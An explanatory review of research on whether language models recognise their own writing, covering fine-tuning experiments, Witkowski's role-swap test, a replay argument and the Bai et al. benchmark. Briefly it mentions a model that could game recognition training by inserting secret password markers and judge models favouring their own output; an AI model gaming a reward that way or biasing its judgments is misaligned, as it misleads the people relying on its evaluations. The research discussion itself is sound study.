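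Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point when the data respond weakly enough to changes in the rule's settings, specifically when ε < γ/β. Here ε limits how far the data can move for a given change in the settings, γ measures how sharply the loss rises away from its minimum, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change. Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ, which is less than 1. The proof assumes that the loss has a single bowl shape, which is not true of large neural networks, so it offers no guarantee for language models. It still gives a reason to worry less about small changes in a model's writing than about large ones.

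Under the rule that scored 75%, M did better partly because its text had become easier to recognise. A model that began every reply with a secret password could score almost 100% for the same reason. Standard supervised fine-tuning doesn't directly push a model towards adding such markers, because the texts stay fixed while the weights change. A method that let the model write new texts and rewarded it for recognising them would create an incentive to add them.

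Researchers can stop the label from changing in two ways. They can freeze the generator, keeping the original model to write the texts and training only a copy to judge them. This makes the task an ordinary classification problem, like spam filtering, but the copy learns to recognise the original's texts, which may no longer resemble its own. Alternatively, they can collect new text from each *checkpoint*, a version of the weights saved during training.

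Tagade and colleagues did the latter. They built sets of 2,000 pairs, each with one summary of a news article by Claude and one by the checkpoint they were about to fine-tune. They said this was to preserve the "self" in self-recognition. For instance, if they had already trained a model on bad medical advice, that version wrote the summaries for the next stage. This doesn't remove the problem entirely, because the weights change from the first update, so by the end of training the "self" summaries come from a slightly older model. Repeating the process would help if each round changed the model's writing less than the last.

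Training for other purposes can also affect self-recognition. In Tagade and colleagues' experiments, harmful fine-tuning reduced it to about chance for every combination of model and dataset except one. The model might have lost a distinctive style or the ability to judge. To find out which, one could have the checkpoints from before and after fine-tuning judge each other's summaries. If the old checkpoint could still distinguish the new one's summaries from Claude's, the style would probably have survived.

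### Does training for the test defeat it?

Another objection is that a model trained to pass a self-recognition test has not shown that it can recognise itself. Oktar, Okur and Turkan (2020) make a similar point in *Self-recognition in conversational agents*. In their test, a program has to work out whether it is talking to a different program, to a second copy of itself or to its own output fed back to it. A perfect copy would give the same replies as the program itself, so no finite conversation could rule the copy out. They consider having the program look up the address of the memory it occupies and check whether the other party has the same one, but they insist that the program must find this method for itself. Building it in, they write, would be like implanting a mirror-recognition chip in a monkey's brain and watching the monkey recognise itself.

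Oktar and colleagues make the chip comparison about hard-coding, not about training on examples, but the extension is natural. They require their program to succeed without supervision, and they remark that in supervised learning "the power lies within the expert" who labelled the data. On this view, fine-tuning a model on texts marked "self" and "other" is a slow way of implanting the chip. The forum author's defence of the pasted-reply test also depends on the behaviour being spontaneous.

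But people learn to recognise themselves too. A parent who holds a child up to a mirror and says "that's you" is giving the child something very like a labelled example, and adults often find their own recorded voice strange until they get used to it. We don't conclude from this that people can't really recognise themselves. Oktar and colleagues describe experiments in which monkeys, which normally fail the mirror test, passed it after researchers trained them to connect what they saw in the mirror with the position of their own bodies. They cite such work to support the idea that self-recognition comes in degrees.

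Spontaneity is also an awkward standard for language models, because training produces everything they can do. Even a behaviour that no one intended to train may come from examples in the training data.

I suspect the chip seems like cheating because we imagine it doing something very limited. Suppose it stores a picture of the monkey's face and makes the monkey touch its forehead whenever that picture appears in the mirror. If someone shaved the monkey, the chip would stop working. The trained monkeys had learned a connection between what they saw and where their bodies were, which should still hold after a shave.

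Two robots that learned to recognise themselves show a similar contrast. The earlier one learned the usual delay between sending a command to its motors and seeing something move, and could recognise its own movements by that delay. Oktar and colleagues, who describe both robots, point out that it would struggle next to another robot from the same manufacturer, which would have nearly the same delay. The later one learned a statistical model of how the movement it saw was related to its own motor activity, so it relied on something much more closely tied to what it was doing at the time.

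This suggests a better test than asking whether anyone trained the model. Researchers could train the model to recognise its own writing, then change how it writes without giving it new labels. The dot in Gallup's mirror test was a change of this kind. If the model still claims texts in its old style, it has memorised a profile. If it claims texts in its new style, its answers depend in some way on how it writes now.

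### What GPT-3.5 learned from 500 articles

Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, which are now old models, to recognise their own summaries of news articles from two collections, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail. Each training example contained an article and two summaries, one by the model being trained and the other by a person or one of two other models. The model had to answer "1" or "2" to show which summary it had written. The researchers trained each model on 500 articles from one collection, then tested it on the other 500 from that collection and on articles from the second collection.

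The recognition score is the share of probability that the model gave to the correct option, so guessing scores 0.5. GPT-3.5 started at about that level. After training on 500 XSUM articles, it scored 0.896 on new XSUM articles and 0.738 on CNN/DailyMail. After training on 500 CNN/DailyMail articles, it scored 0.959 on new articles from that source and 0.764 on XSUM. Training also helped somewhat against Claude 2, which had not supplied any training examples. When GPT-3.5 judged XSUM summaries one at a time, training on CNN/DailyMail raised its score against Claude 2 from 0.505 to 0.691, so it had learned more than the habits of the three rival writers in its training data.

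The paper states that both models exceeded 90% accuracy after training on 500 examples, but its detailed results for Llama 2 don't support this. Trained and tested on XSUM, Llama 2 averaged 0.454, slightly worse than guessing. In a separate count, the same model was right in both orders on 65% of pairs and wrong in both on 8%, which is hard to reconcile with that average. The results for GPT-3.5 are more consistent.

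The researchers also trained GPT-3.5 to pick the longer summary, the one with more vowels, or the more readable one. They then asked all the trained models which summary they had written and, separately, which one they preferred. The scores below show how strongly GPT-3.5 chose its own summary for each question, on test articles from the same collection as the training articles.

| GPT-3.5 trained to pick | XSUM: "wrote" | XSUM: "prefer" | CNN/DailyMail: "wrote" | CNN/DailyMail: "prefer" |
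|---|---|---|---|---|
| no training | 0.535 | 0.582 | 0.481 | 0.431 |
| its own summary | 0.896 | 0.898 | 0.959 | 0.970 |
| the longer summary | 0.572 | 0.567 | 0.169 | 0.188 |
| the one with more vowels | 0.600 | 0.598 | 0.176 | 0.171 |
| the more readable one | 0.405 | 0.399 | 0.617 | 0.629 |

Panickssery and colleagues take the close match between the two scores as evidence that models prefer their own texts because they recognise them. They count the models trained on other tasks as further support, because their scores fall on the same line.

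The table also fits a simpler explanation, in which each model learned one way of choosing between two summaries and applied it to every question. That would explain why a model trained to pick the longer summary gives nearly the same answers about authorship and preference. If so, the model trained to pick its own summary may have learned only which kind of summary is marked correct, without responding to the word "you".

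Length could have been a large part of the pattern it learned. The model trained on length scored only 0.169 for recognition on CNN/DailyMail. If it was still choosing the longer summary, a model that always chose the shorter one would have scored about 0.83. Panickssery and colleagues respond to a similar worry in an earlier version of their paper. They argue that if a model recognises itself by its verbosity, verbosity is part of how it recognises itself, not a competing explanation. That is reasonable, because people also recognise their handwriting by its features, but the argument only works if the model knows that the feature is its own.

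Some evidence suggests that training on "self" labels teaches a model more than how to sort texts. Tagade and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 one of four kinds of benign training before harmful training: self-recognition, correct financial advice, correct medical advice or general knowledge questions. All four reduced its average misbehaviour, but only self-recognition training improved all four measures they used. They also found that training with random "self" labels made the effects of harmful training worse. These results would be surprising if "self" were just an arbitrary name for one set of texts.

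I wouldn't put much weight on these results, though. When the benign training came *after* the harmful training, all four kinds worked about equally well, reducing average misalignment from 0.49 to between 0.05 and 0.08. The other kinds of training also used different material as well as different questions. A closer comparison would use the same pairs of summaries and ask which one Claude wrote. The labels would then carry identical information, so any remaining difference would have to come from asking the model about itself.

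The trained GPT-3.5 appears to have judged summaries written before its training. Panickssery and colleagues don't say so outright, but they collected summaries from the original models, used those for half of the articles in training and kept the rest for testing. In a separate comparison, judges slightly preferred the original summaries, on average, to new ones by the trained models. Some training runs had damaged the models' writing so badly that their summaries contained only the characters "1" and "2". A model in that state might still pick out the original model's summary correctly, but it would no longer write anything like it.

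The 2024 experiments are therefore ordinary supervised learning, and they show that GPT-3.5 could learn to recognise the summaries of an earlier version of itself. They don't show whether its answers would have changed along with its own style, because the same model wrote the "self" summaries in both training and the test.

I think the claim that self-attribution can't be reduced to supervised learning holds only in a limited form. Once a researcher records which checkpoint wrote each text and which one is answering, every question has a definite right answer, and scores can be interpreted as in any other classification task. But training produces a new checkpoint, which, strictly speaking, did not write the texts previously labelled "self". Whether those texts still count as its own depends on how much a model can change and remain the same author, which no accuracy score can settle.

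## What must be true for a text to count as the model's own?

To score a self-attribution test, an experimenter first has to decide which texts are the model's own. *A Turing Test for Self-Awareness*, a 2024 preprint by Cameron Witkowski that has not gone through peer review, gives an exact rule for this. It considers any system that sends outputs into the world and receives inputs from it. Some of those inputs are the system's own earlier outputs, and the rest originate in the world. The system passes the test if it can tell which are which. A child who points at a mirror and says "that's me" passes, while an infant who stares blankly at the reflection does not.

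Outputs can return to the system that produced them by short or long routes. Witkowski pictures these routes as nested dolls, with a person's own thoughts innermost, followed by bodily sensations and movements, then possessions, then effects on other people. A driver whose wheels spin on ice, for example, notices that the car is no longer responding to her controls. For a language model the route is very short, because the model reads each new token at the next step.

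The formal version treats the transcript at time *t* as the state of the system, x(t). At each step the user either supplies a token, u(t), or supplies none, written u(t) = ∅. The transcript then grows by one token:

x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t), if u(t) ≠ ∅

x(t+1) = x(t) + x′, with x′ drawn from P(x′ | x(t)), if u(t) = ∅

A token is the model's own only if the model sampled it while the user supplied nothing, whatever the token looks like. All other tokens come from outside the model, including the role labels, which the software adds. Because ownership applies to single tokens, a reply can be partly the model's and partly someone else's.

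The formal rule is stricter than the informal description. If a user copies a model's reply and pastes it back, the model's earlier output returns as input, much like a reflection. But the user supplied every token of the pasted message, so under the formal rule none of it is the model's. *The Mirror Test* takes the opposite view, arguing that recognising one's own words inside someone else's message is exactly what a mirror test measures.

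### Swapping the roles

In an ordinary chat transcript, the model wrote every turn labelled "assistant", so a model that can read the labels can say which turns it wrote. Witkowski compares this to telling people what to answer before giving them a survey. He illustrates the problem with Oedipus, who knows of a prophecy about the son of Laius and Jocasta before he knows that he is that son. A model might likewise know what "the assistant" said without knowing that it was the assistant.

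His control swaps the roles, so that the model writes the user's turns and a person writes the assistant's. He argues that a self-aware model should still know which words it produced, just as a person in a mask still knows whose face is behind it. The experiment needs an interface that continues raw text, because chat interfaces always put the model in the assistant's role.

If the roles were swapped in every conversation, a model could still score 100% by always answering "the user". The test has to mix swapped and ordinary conversations so that any fixed answer is right half the time. The published conversations include both kinds.

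### What GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 answered

Witkowski tested GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct and a small Llama 3 model, both now long out of date. He held a conversation with each model, then asked it which of the two speakers it had been.

In one conversation, Anthony asks Sarah, a bank employee, for his account balance. GPT-3.5 wrote Anthony's lines. When asked which character it had been, it gave "Sarah" a probability of 94.29% and "Anthony" 2.59%. The first version of the preprint reports that it answered "Sarah" every time the question was repeated or the options were reordered.

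Two conversations with Llama 3 are between Jane and John, one of whom claims to be an AI developed by Meta. In the first, John claims to be the AI, but Llama wrote Jane's lines. It correctly answered "Jane", with a probability of 69.11% against 4.91% for "John". In the second, Jane claims to be the AI, but Llama wrote John's lines. It again answered "Jane", this time wrongly, at 76.79% against 6.56%. The name seems to have mattered more than anything Llama had written, and Witkowski remarks that names often had a large effect.

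The wording of the question also affected the answers. When he told GPT-3.5 that it was a subject in an experiment, it usually said it had been the user. This was right after a conversation about rectangles but wrong after one about machine learning. When he told it that it was a language model, it usually said it had been the system, his name for the assistant's role. He concluded that neither model could reliably identify its own part.

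That may well be true, but the evidence is thin. The preprint includes eight conversations, and the model answers correctly in three. Flipping a coin would give three or fewer correct answers 36% of the time, and a model that was right 70% of the time would do that badly about 6% of the time. Even these figures assume that the eight conversations are a fair sample. The preprint describes them as a selection and doesn't give the total number. Its first version adds rough error rates for two of them, about 50% and 90%. Those rates come from repeating the question after a single conversation, so they measure how stable an answer is, not how often the model recognises itself.

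The pattern of answers is more informative than the score. GPT-3.5 tended to choose the character that fitted the description it had just read, so when the question called it a language model, it chose the helpful character who answered questions. This is a sensible guess for a reader with no memory of the conversation, because language models nearly always write the assistant's lines, but the experiment was designed to make it wrong.

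In the conversation about rectangles, Witkowski wrote the assistant's lines, and at one point he typed "would by" for "would be" and called the rectangle a triangle. Fluent models seldom make spelling mistakes of that kind, so a careful reader could have guessed that a person wrote those lines. GPT-3.5 did disown them, but it also disowned the assistant's lines in the conversation about machine learning, which it had written itself, so nothing suggests that it noticed the errors.

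### From passing the test to being self-aware

Witkowski holds that a system is self-aware if it can tell its own outputs from the world's, because that is what self-awareness means. He distinguishes self-awareness from consciousness, agency and free will, but argues that no machine can interpret meaning or truly understand anything without it, so passing this test would be a major result.

A speakerphone passes Witkowski's test. To stop callers from hearing their own voices echo back, the phone keeps a copy of the sound it sends to its loudspeaker and subtracts that sound from what the microphone picks up. It separates its own output from the sounds of the room continuously and rather well, but no one would say that it understands the conversation. *Self-recognition in conversational agents* rules out built-in mechanisms, which would exclude the phone, but Witkowski sets no such condition.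 He could reply that the phone has a low level of self-awareness, since he describes his test as crude and thinks that self-awareness comes in levels. But then inferring understanding from self-awareness would require a much richer kind of self-awareness than his test detects.

Failing the test proves little either. Witkowski expects that people with intact memory could pick out their own messages from a recent text exchange with the names removed. A person with severe amnesia might fail even with messages from that morning because she had forgotten writing them, but she would still know that she was hungry and that the hand on the table was hers. A language model could also fail for lack of memory, so the preprint's results can't show whether the models lacked self-awareness or only a record of what they had done.

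### Five texts and five definitions

The formal rule is still useful without the claim about self-awareness, but few experiments could adopt it. Most show the model a text in a fresh conversation, where the experimenter has supplied every token, so under that rule the text would never count as the model's own. Bai and colleagues ask whether the evaluating model generated the text. Davidson and colleagues still count a model's answers as its own after clearing the context. Both use a wider definition, which counts a text as the model's own if the same weights produced it in any conversation.

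Other definitions are possible. People say that GPT-4 wrote an essay without asking which version they were using, which suggests counting the output of every checkpoint with that name. Someone who thinks of the assistant as a character that the model plays might count only what the model wrote in that character. One could also count any text that the model would have written in reply to the same request, whether or not it actually did.

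The table applies these definitions to five difficult cases. In the last row, a person happened to type the prefill without copying it from the model.

| Text | Sampled in this conversation | Sampled from these weights | Sampled from any version | Written in the current character | What the model would have written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same weights, another conversation | no | yes | yes | if the character was the same | usually |
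| Earlier checkpoint | no | no | yes | if the character was the same | if training changed little |
| Same weights, another persona | only if it was earlier in this conversation | yes | yes | no | rarely |
| Reply from this conversation with someone's edits | unedited words only | unedited words only | unedited words only | unedited words only | if the edits are likely ones |
| Prefill identical to the model's own reply | no | no | no | no | yes |

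The best definition depends on the purpose. A model that favours its own writing when grading essays will also favour essays it wrote in other conversations, because its preferences are the same in all of them, so a study of bias should count all text generated by the same weights. But if a model has promised a user to check a calculation, a copy talking to someone else has not made that promise, so only text from the current conversation should count.

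The definition based on weights has a sharp but odd boundary, since changing a single weight out of billions would make all of a model's past writing count as another model's. Counting every version as the same model avoids this but leaves no clear boundary, because a developer could retrain a model so heavily that it kept nothing but its name.

Some researchers regard a language model as a simulator that can play any character in its training data and has no identity of its own. On that view, text the model writes as a pirate is no more or less its own than text it writes as an assistant. *From Simulation to Enaction* describes a relevant experiment in which five models were told to write as a pirate or as a scientist, and then read the results while their confidence in predicting the next token was measured. Each model was more confident on its own pirate text than on pirate text from any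 of the others, so the text kept something distinctive of the model that wrote it, even in persona.

The persona also had an effect. When one Llama model read its own text under eight personas, it was more confident when the reading persona matched the one that wrote the text, and most confident when both were the default assistant. Its predictions therefore depended on both which model wrote the text and which persona that model was using. This finding about Llama doesn't settle which of the two should decide authorship.

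Whether an identical prefill counts as the model's own text depends on how it was produced. In a story by Jorge Luis Borges, Pierre Menard, a modern author, sets out to compose, without copying, pages that match *Don Quixote* word for word. Menard's pages would be his own, although no reader could tell them from Cervantes's, while a photocopy of *Don Quixote* is still by Cervantes. Likewise, if an experimenter copies a reply from one run of a model into another, the words come from the model's weights, but the model did not sample them in the conversation where they now appear. If the experimenter thought of the same words independently, the model never sampled them.

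Only the last definition in the table counts such a text as the model's own. It is convenient because it needs no records of who wrote what, but it also excludes some text that a model did write. Model M, from the earlier example, opens one reply in ten with "Well". If a text needed a probability of at least 0.3 to count, those openings would not count as M's own.

### Texts that someone has changed

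"Did you write this?" is hard to answer with yes or no when a text has been edited, so Zhu and colleagues instead ask the model that wrote a story which part of the altered version is not its own. Across six models and 36,000 stories, the writers consistently did better than guessing, but accuracy varied a good deal between pairs of writer and editor. Some models' changes were much easier to spot than others', and one model could be good at finding a second model's changes while the second was poor at finding the first's. Changes were harder to find in longer stories and near the beginning or end of a story.

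A writer could find the changed sentences without recognising its own style. A changed sentence may contradict the rest of the story or break its rhythm, and a good proofreader can notice this in a stranger's work. When the writer and editor are the same model, the same weights produced both the story and the change, so no part of the text is foreign under the definition based on weights. The expected answer makes sense only if "own" means belonging to the original draft.

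In *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026), a program replaced the word "the" with an unrelated one, such as "scarf", each time a model wrote it in an answer, and the model had to continue from the altered text. Each of 19 models answered 100 factual questions with 101 different substitutes. Three of the 19 then judged all the replies by majority vote.

The models identified the word swap in fewer than 0.1% of the replies, and no model did so in more than 1.3% of its own. More often, a model said that something was out of place but explained it wrongly. In one reply about the days of the week, Qwen2.5-72B apologised for the word "rowboat" and said it had meant to write something else. One of Google's Gemma models said it had been trying to be playful. Both models took responsibility for words that counted as part of the world under Witkowski's rule.

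The low figure somewhat overstates the failure. Cetoli wanted to see what the models would say unprompted, so he never asked them whether anyone had interfered. The program also kept replacing "the" throughout the reply, so if a model tried to name the missing word, that word would have been replaced too. One model did write that lantern "is replaced with lantern".

Substitutions affected the models' predictions even when the models did not mention them. In all 19 models, the tokens that followed a substitution were less predictable on average than those in an undisturbed answer. But replacing "the" with "scarf" makes any sentence harder to continue, whoever wrote it. Placing the same altered sentences in a user's message would show whether any of the effect depends on authorship.

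Paraphrase is harder to classify, since the wording and the content may have different authors. *AI Content Self-Detection for Transformer-based Large Language Models* (2023) tested whether early chatbots could recognise text they had generated and text they had paraphrased. ChatGPT could distinguish its generated text from human writing but was not clearly better than chance with its paraphrases. Claude showed the reverse pattern. If a model's "own" text means the tokens it sampled, a paraphrase is entirely its own, even when every idea came from someone else.

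### The replay argument

Witkowski's rule makes ownership depend on the sampling of a token. A model can use that event as evidence only if it leaves a trace. One argument holds that in an ordinary transformer, the kind of network behind current chatbots, sampling leaves no trace except the token itself. The argument as applied to self-attribution is a reconstruction, but its main premise is standard. *PatchLens* (2026) and *State over Tokens* (2025) both explain that the model has only its weights and the transcript to work with at each step.

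This holds even though the software stores some of the model's intermediate results in a *key-value cache*, because the cache exists to save time. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024), a textbook, presents it as a way to avoid repeating computations, and *State over Tokens* points out that the model could recompute everything in it from the tokens.

In one history, a user asks a question and the model samples a reply. In another, the user asks the same question, but an experimenter inserts the same reply in the assistant's turn, token for token and with the same labels. In both, the user then asks, "Did you write that?"

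1. The model's internal states, and its probabilities for the next token, depend only on its weights and the tokens in the transcript.
2. The weights are the same in both histories, and so are the tokens.
3. The internal states are therefore the same, and the model has the same probability, *p*, of answering "yes".
4. The correct answer is "yes" in the first history and "no" in the second.
5. The model is right with probability *p* in the first and 1 − *p* in the second, so if the two are equally common, it is right half the time.

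Training does not change step 5. It may change *p*, but *p* will still be the same in both histories. It also doesn't help if the model plans its reply while reading the question and later checks the reply against that plan, because the question is the same in both histories and so the plan is too. *From Simulation to Enaction* found evidence of such a check in one model, which stopped reporting that a reply had been inserted once the researchers altered its stored plan to match the reply.

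Most inserted text differs from what the model would have written, so the tokens are evidence of where they came from. Suppose M samples half of the opening words in a set of transcripts, and an experimenter inserts the other half using Q's probabilities. M opens with "Certainly" 60% of the time and Q 20%, so M is right 75% of the time if it claims every transcript that opens with "Certainly". The best possible accuracy over all the openings is 70%, the figure given earlier for telling M from Q, because the two problems are mathematically the same.

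If the experimenter draws the inserted words from M's probabilities instead, the best possible accuracy falls to 50%. *A Mirror Test for LLMs* included a similar condition, in which the other source was a second copy of Claude Opus 4.6 playing the same game. Opus had done well against easier opponents but fell to about chance in this condition, as the experimenters expected.

Requiring that the model actually wrote the text therefore makes the correct label definite without giving the model any new evidence. In the example with Q, a stricter experimenter would be right that the inserted quarter of the "Certainly" openings are not M's, but M's best policy is still to claim them all. A definition based on likelihood would count that quarter as M's own, so the same answers would score 100%.

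The argument also explains what Witkowski's control does. In an ordinary chat product, users can't write in the assistant's turn, so the role label is good evidence of who wrote a message, and usually the best the model has. Swapping the roles makes that evidence useless and leaves only style and content. A model that failed after the swap would be like someone reading a chat on a borrowed phone, with the names missing and the messages on the wrong sides.

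### Exceptions, and the comparison with memory

The first premise is not true of every system. Some software shortens long conversations by deleting the oldest text while keeping the cached results for the rest. The model computed those results while the deleted text was still in its context, so they may hold traces of it. Recomputing everything can also give slightly different rounding errors from generating one token at a time. A model could in principle detect the difference, though that would be a strange basis for self-knowledge.

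A model's internal state has to record which tokens the model sampled. A state that only lasts from one token to the next is not enough. A recurrent network has such a state, but it updates the state from an inserted token just as it does from a sampled one. Recording the difference would take little storage. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) analyses generators that carry only a small number of bits from step to step, and a single bit per token would be enough to mark it as sampled or inserted.

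Memory tools and logs can give a model a written record of what it wrote. If a model saves a note of what it wrote and reads the note later, the two histories no longer contain the same tokens, and the replay argument doesn't apply. A model with access to the developer's server logs could look up the answer. This evidence is only as reliable as the record, and anyone who can forge the note can mislead the model. The model also has to use what it reads. *My system denied having memories*, a forum post, describes a search of 88 calls to a model that found one in which the model denied having memories that were present in its context. The post calls this an anecdote.

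People have something much closer to the missing bit. When a person moves an arm, the brain keeps a copy of the command and compares it with what the senses report, which is one reason people can't tickle themselves. Witkowski quotes an account of this mechanism by the neuroscientist Kalina Christoff and colleagues, and suggests that machines may need something similar to pass his test. Someone who has written a letter may also remember the room, the sentence she crossed out and why she wrote at all, none of which is in the letter. If a forger produced exactly the words she would have written, she could still say that she had never sat down to write them.

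Her memory can still be wrong. People sometimes mistake another person's idea for their own, and songwriters have lost court cases over tunes they believed they had invented. In principle, the replay argument applies to people too. If someone could put her brain into the state it would have been in had she written the letter, she would claim it with complete confidence. Nobody knows how to do that to a brain, but anyone who can type in the assistant's turn can do it to a language model.

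## How well do models identify their own text when it is shown to them later?

Studies disagree about whether a language model can recognise its own text without special training. In one early study, GPT-4 was right 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A later study of ten models found that none did better than always answering "no". These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies compared the models' text with text from different sources and measured success differently.

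### Picking one summary out of two

The GPT-4 figure comes from a paired test on news summaries that Panickssery and colleagues ran without fine-tuning. GPT-3.5 scored close to chance on the same test, so the ability was far from general even then, and GPT-4 is now several generations old.

A model can go a long way in a test like this by noticing something trivial. Ackerman and Panickssery ran paired tests on the chat version of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, with at least a thousand texts from each of four collections. Two consisted of summaries of news stories, from CNN and from the BBC (a collection called XSUM). DOLLY contained answers drawn from Wikipedia articles, and SAD contained continuations of passages from sources such as Reddit and the EU's AI Act. Llama beat chance against human writers on all four. However, its CNN summaries were longer than the human ones in 98% of pairs,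 its XSUM summaries in 96%, and its SAD continuations in 83%. A rule of "pick the longer one" would have scored exactly that. (The paper's caption describes these as the pairs where Llama's text was shorter, but the typical length ratios of 1.4 to 1.5 show that it has them the wrong way round.)

When the test was repeated with all the texts cut to the same length, Llama could still tell its own writing from people's, though mostly less well. It lost most or all of its ability to tell its writing from that of other chat models. On DOLLY, where people wrote more than Llama did, trimming improved its score against them because it had been using length in a way that led to wrong answers.

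Using length as a clue may still count as self-recognition, since writing long summaries is part of the model's style. The best evidence on this comes from the base version of the same model, which was trained to continue text but had none of the later training that makes it an assistant. It also wrote longer news summaries than people did and used length as a clue, but it attributed the longer summary to someone else. Both versions distinguished between the two kinds of text, but only the chat version correctly identified its own. Ackerman and Panickssery infer that the chat version learned to do this from exposure to its own output during the later training.

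This evidence comes closer than any accuracy score to what the demanding view requires, because it separates noticing a difference between texts from knowing which text is one's own. But it covers only one clue, length, in one pair of models, and a model that guessed whether its own text was the longer or the shorter would be right half the time.

Llama would have done better in most comparisons by picking the text with lower perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to the model. Its own text had lower perplexity than the human text in 99% of the SAD pairs, 80% of the CNN pairs, 64% of the DOLLY pairs and 54% of the XSUM pairs. Yet its choices barely correlated with perplexity (0.16 or less), so it wasn't applying the likelihood rule from the classification view, even in the crude form that uses only its own probabilities.

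### One's own answer or the best one?

In 2024, Davidson and colleagues found that none of the ten leading models they tested could consistently pick out its own answers to questions the models had written. The models tended to use a different shallow strategy, picking the answer they judged best, and they broadly agreed on which model's answers were best.

With this strategy, the strongest writer in the group will choose its own answers more often than chance and appear to recognise them, while a weak writer will choose other models' answers and score below chance. GPT-4's 73.5% and GPT-3.5's near-chance score fit this pattern, but they fit equally well with the simpler idea that more capable models are better at the task.

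The same problem affects the link between recognition and *self-preference*, a judge model's tendency to rate its own output above work that people consider equally good. If a model answers "which did you write?" by choosing the summary it rates highest, the recognition and preference scores that Panickssery and colleagues compared will be correlated even if the model doesn't recognise its own text.

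Bai and colleagues argue that recognition cannot be the main cause of self-preference, because their models mostly failed to recognise their own text and a model must recognise its text before it can prefer it. It is doubtful that preference requires recognition. Someone might prefer their mother's soup in a blind tasting without knowing she made it, because it tastes the way they expect soup to taste. A model could likewise favour its own text because the features are familiar. Bai and colleagues themselves suggest that familiar stylistic patterns explain the bias, and that explanation does not require recognition.

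Researchers could test whether a model recognises its own text or just picks the better answer by using only pairs in which independent readers rate the model's own text as worse. The model should still claim its own text if it recognises it, but should claim the other text if it is picking the better answer.

### One text at a time

A model shown only one text can't directly apply rules like "pick the longer one" or "pick the better one". Ackerman and Panickssery showed Llama one text at a time, with the source material and the writer's instructions, and asked whether it had written the text. The scores below follow their rule of comparing the probabilities of "Yes", so guessing gives 50%.

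| Collection | Chat version | Base version |
|---|---|---|
| CNN | 57.2% | 50.0% |
| XSUM | 61.0% | 50.3% |
| DOLLY | 52.3% | 49.5% |
| SAD | 65.8% | 48.5% |

The results for Llama's chat version on CNN, XSUM and SAD are too good to be luck, but its DOLLY result could be. The base version was at chance on all four datasets. If the chat version had relied only on what human writing looks like, the base version should have done as well, since it was trained on much the same human writing.

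That is a fair argument against one shallow explanation, but not against another. The training that turns a base model into an assistant teaches it to be helpful, polite and upbeat, and usually also that it is an AI assistant. A model that has learned both could infer that it wrote a text because the text sounds like an assistant's. This would let it distinguish its own text from a person's more often than chance, but not from another assistant's, which is roughly what happened in the paired tests once the lengths were equal. Ackerman and Panickssery say much the same about the paired results, and expect models trained on human feedback to be hard to tell from one another. They still call the ability "true" self-recognition. On the classification view, that label is acceptable because Llama separated its texts from the alternative it was given. The demanding view requires the model to recognise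 that it wrote the text itself, not just that an assistant did, and a test that only compares its text with a person's cannot show this.

### A direction that makes Llama claim a text

Ackerman and Panickssery also looked inside the model for what its answers depended on. They took 734 pairs of texts that Llama had judged correctly and with confidence, asked about them again as a choice between two options, such as "Me" and "Someone else", and kept the 290 pairs where it was right about both texts. To get the *direction* they used for steering, they subtracted Llama's average internal state after the human texts from its average state after its own. They also removed the parts that merely made the model more likely to output particular words, such as "A", "Yes" or "I".

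Adding the direction in the middle layers, at the right strength, made Llama claim every text as its own, whoever had written it, and subtracting it made Llama deny writing any of them. Asked who had written a news report about election lawsuits, the unaltered model suggested a journalist. With the direction added, it answered, "I think that I wrote this!" Removing the direction altogether cut the share of texts Llama claimed from about half to under 30%, but had no effect on the base version. Adding the direction at that layer had no effect on the answers to an unrelated yes-or-no question about people's names, so it didn't simply make the model agreeable.

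When the researchers added the direction only to the text Llama was reading, and not to its answer, Llama became more likely to identify that text as its own. This also worked in the paired format, where Llama answers with the number of a text and never has to say "mine".

It is less clear what the direction represents. The texts that activated it most were cheerful and conversational, and those that pushed it the other way were unpleasant or technical. When the researchers amplified it too much, Llama's output became nonsense full of the word "good", and they concluded that the direction partly represents "good". This matters for the argument about self-preference because, if "mine" and "good" overlap inside the model, its answer about whether it wrote a text will partly reflect how good it rates the text, and vice versa.

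The direction also explains little of how Llama normally tells texts apart. Llama was more likely to identify a text as its own when the text activated the direction more strongly, but the correlations were about 0.11 to 0.14, or 1% to 2% of the variation. Removing the direction from Llama's activations on the words of the texts lowered its confidence in the right answer in 53% to 58% of trials, where 50% would mean no effect.

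In classification terms, the direction mostly shifts Llama's threshold for labelling a text as its own, and it adds no information about who wrote the text. The experiment still offers some support for the demanding view, because in the chat version, but not the base version, evidence about style feeds into something that behaves like a concept of "me" and affects the answer. An outside classifier has nothing like this. However, the evidence may be about assistants in general rather than Llama in particular.

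### Why 82% can be a failing score

Bai and colleagues tested whether models could recognise their own text among texts written mostly by other assistants. They gave 20 prompts for stories, technical explanations and opinion essays to ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Grok 4. They collected 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words from each model. Every model then judged all 2,000 texts.

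A model that always answers "no" scores 90%, because only one text in ten is its own. Each correct "yes" adds one text to that total and each wrong "yes" subtracts one, so a model beats this baseline only if more than half of its "yes" answers are right, which is hard when so few of the texts are its own. None of the ten models beat it. They averaged 82.1% on the short texts, with scores from 47.9% to 90.0%, and 72.3% on the long ones, with scores from 11.4% to 90.0%.

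Accuracy fell on longer texts even though they provide more evidence, probably in large part because of one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. An accuracy of 11.4% is possible only if a model says "yes" to at least 79% of the texts. Gemini was the only model that mostly said "yes" to the long texts, so that score must be Gemini's. No model scored above 90% on the short texts, so Gemini's drop could account for up to 7.9 of the 9.8 points by which the average fell. Gemini also reasoned at much greater length about the long texts, which seems to have led it to claim them as its own.

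By contrast, most of the other models (DeepSeek, Qwen, GPT-5 and Grok) almost never claimed a text as their own. In one recorded reasoning trace, GPT-5 explained that it shouldn't claim authorship without being certain. This caution is sensible, but it hides any ability the model has to recognise its own text. Bai and colleagues also suggest that developers may deliberately train commercial models not to recognise themselves, to avoid any appearance of self-consciousness. A model trained this way might fail the test even if it had the ability.

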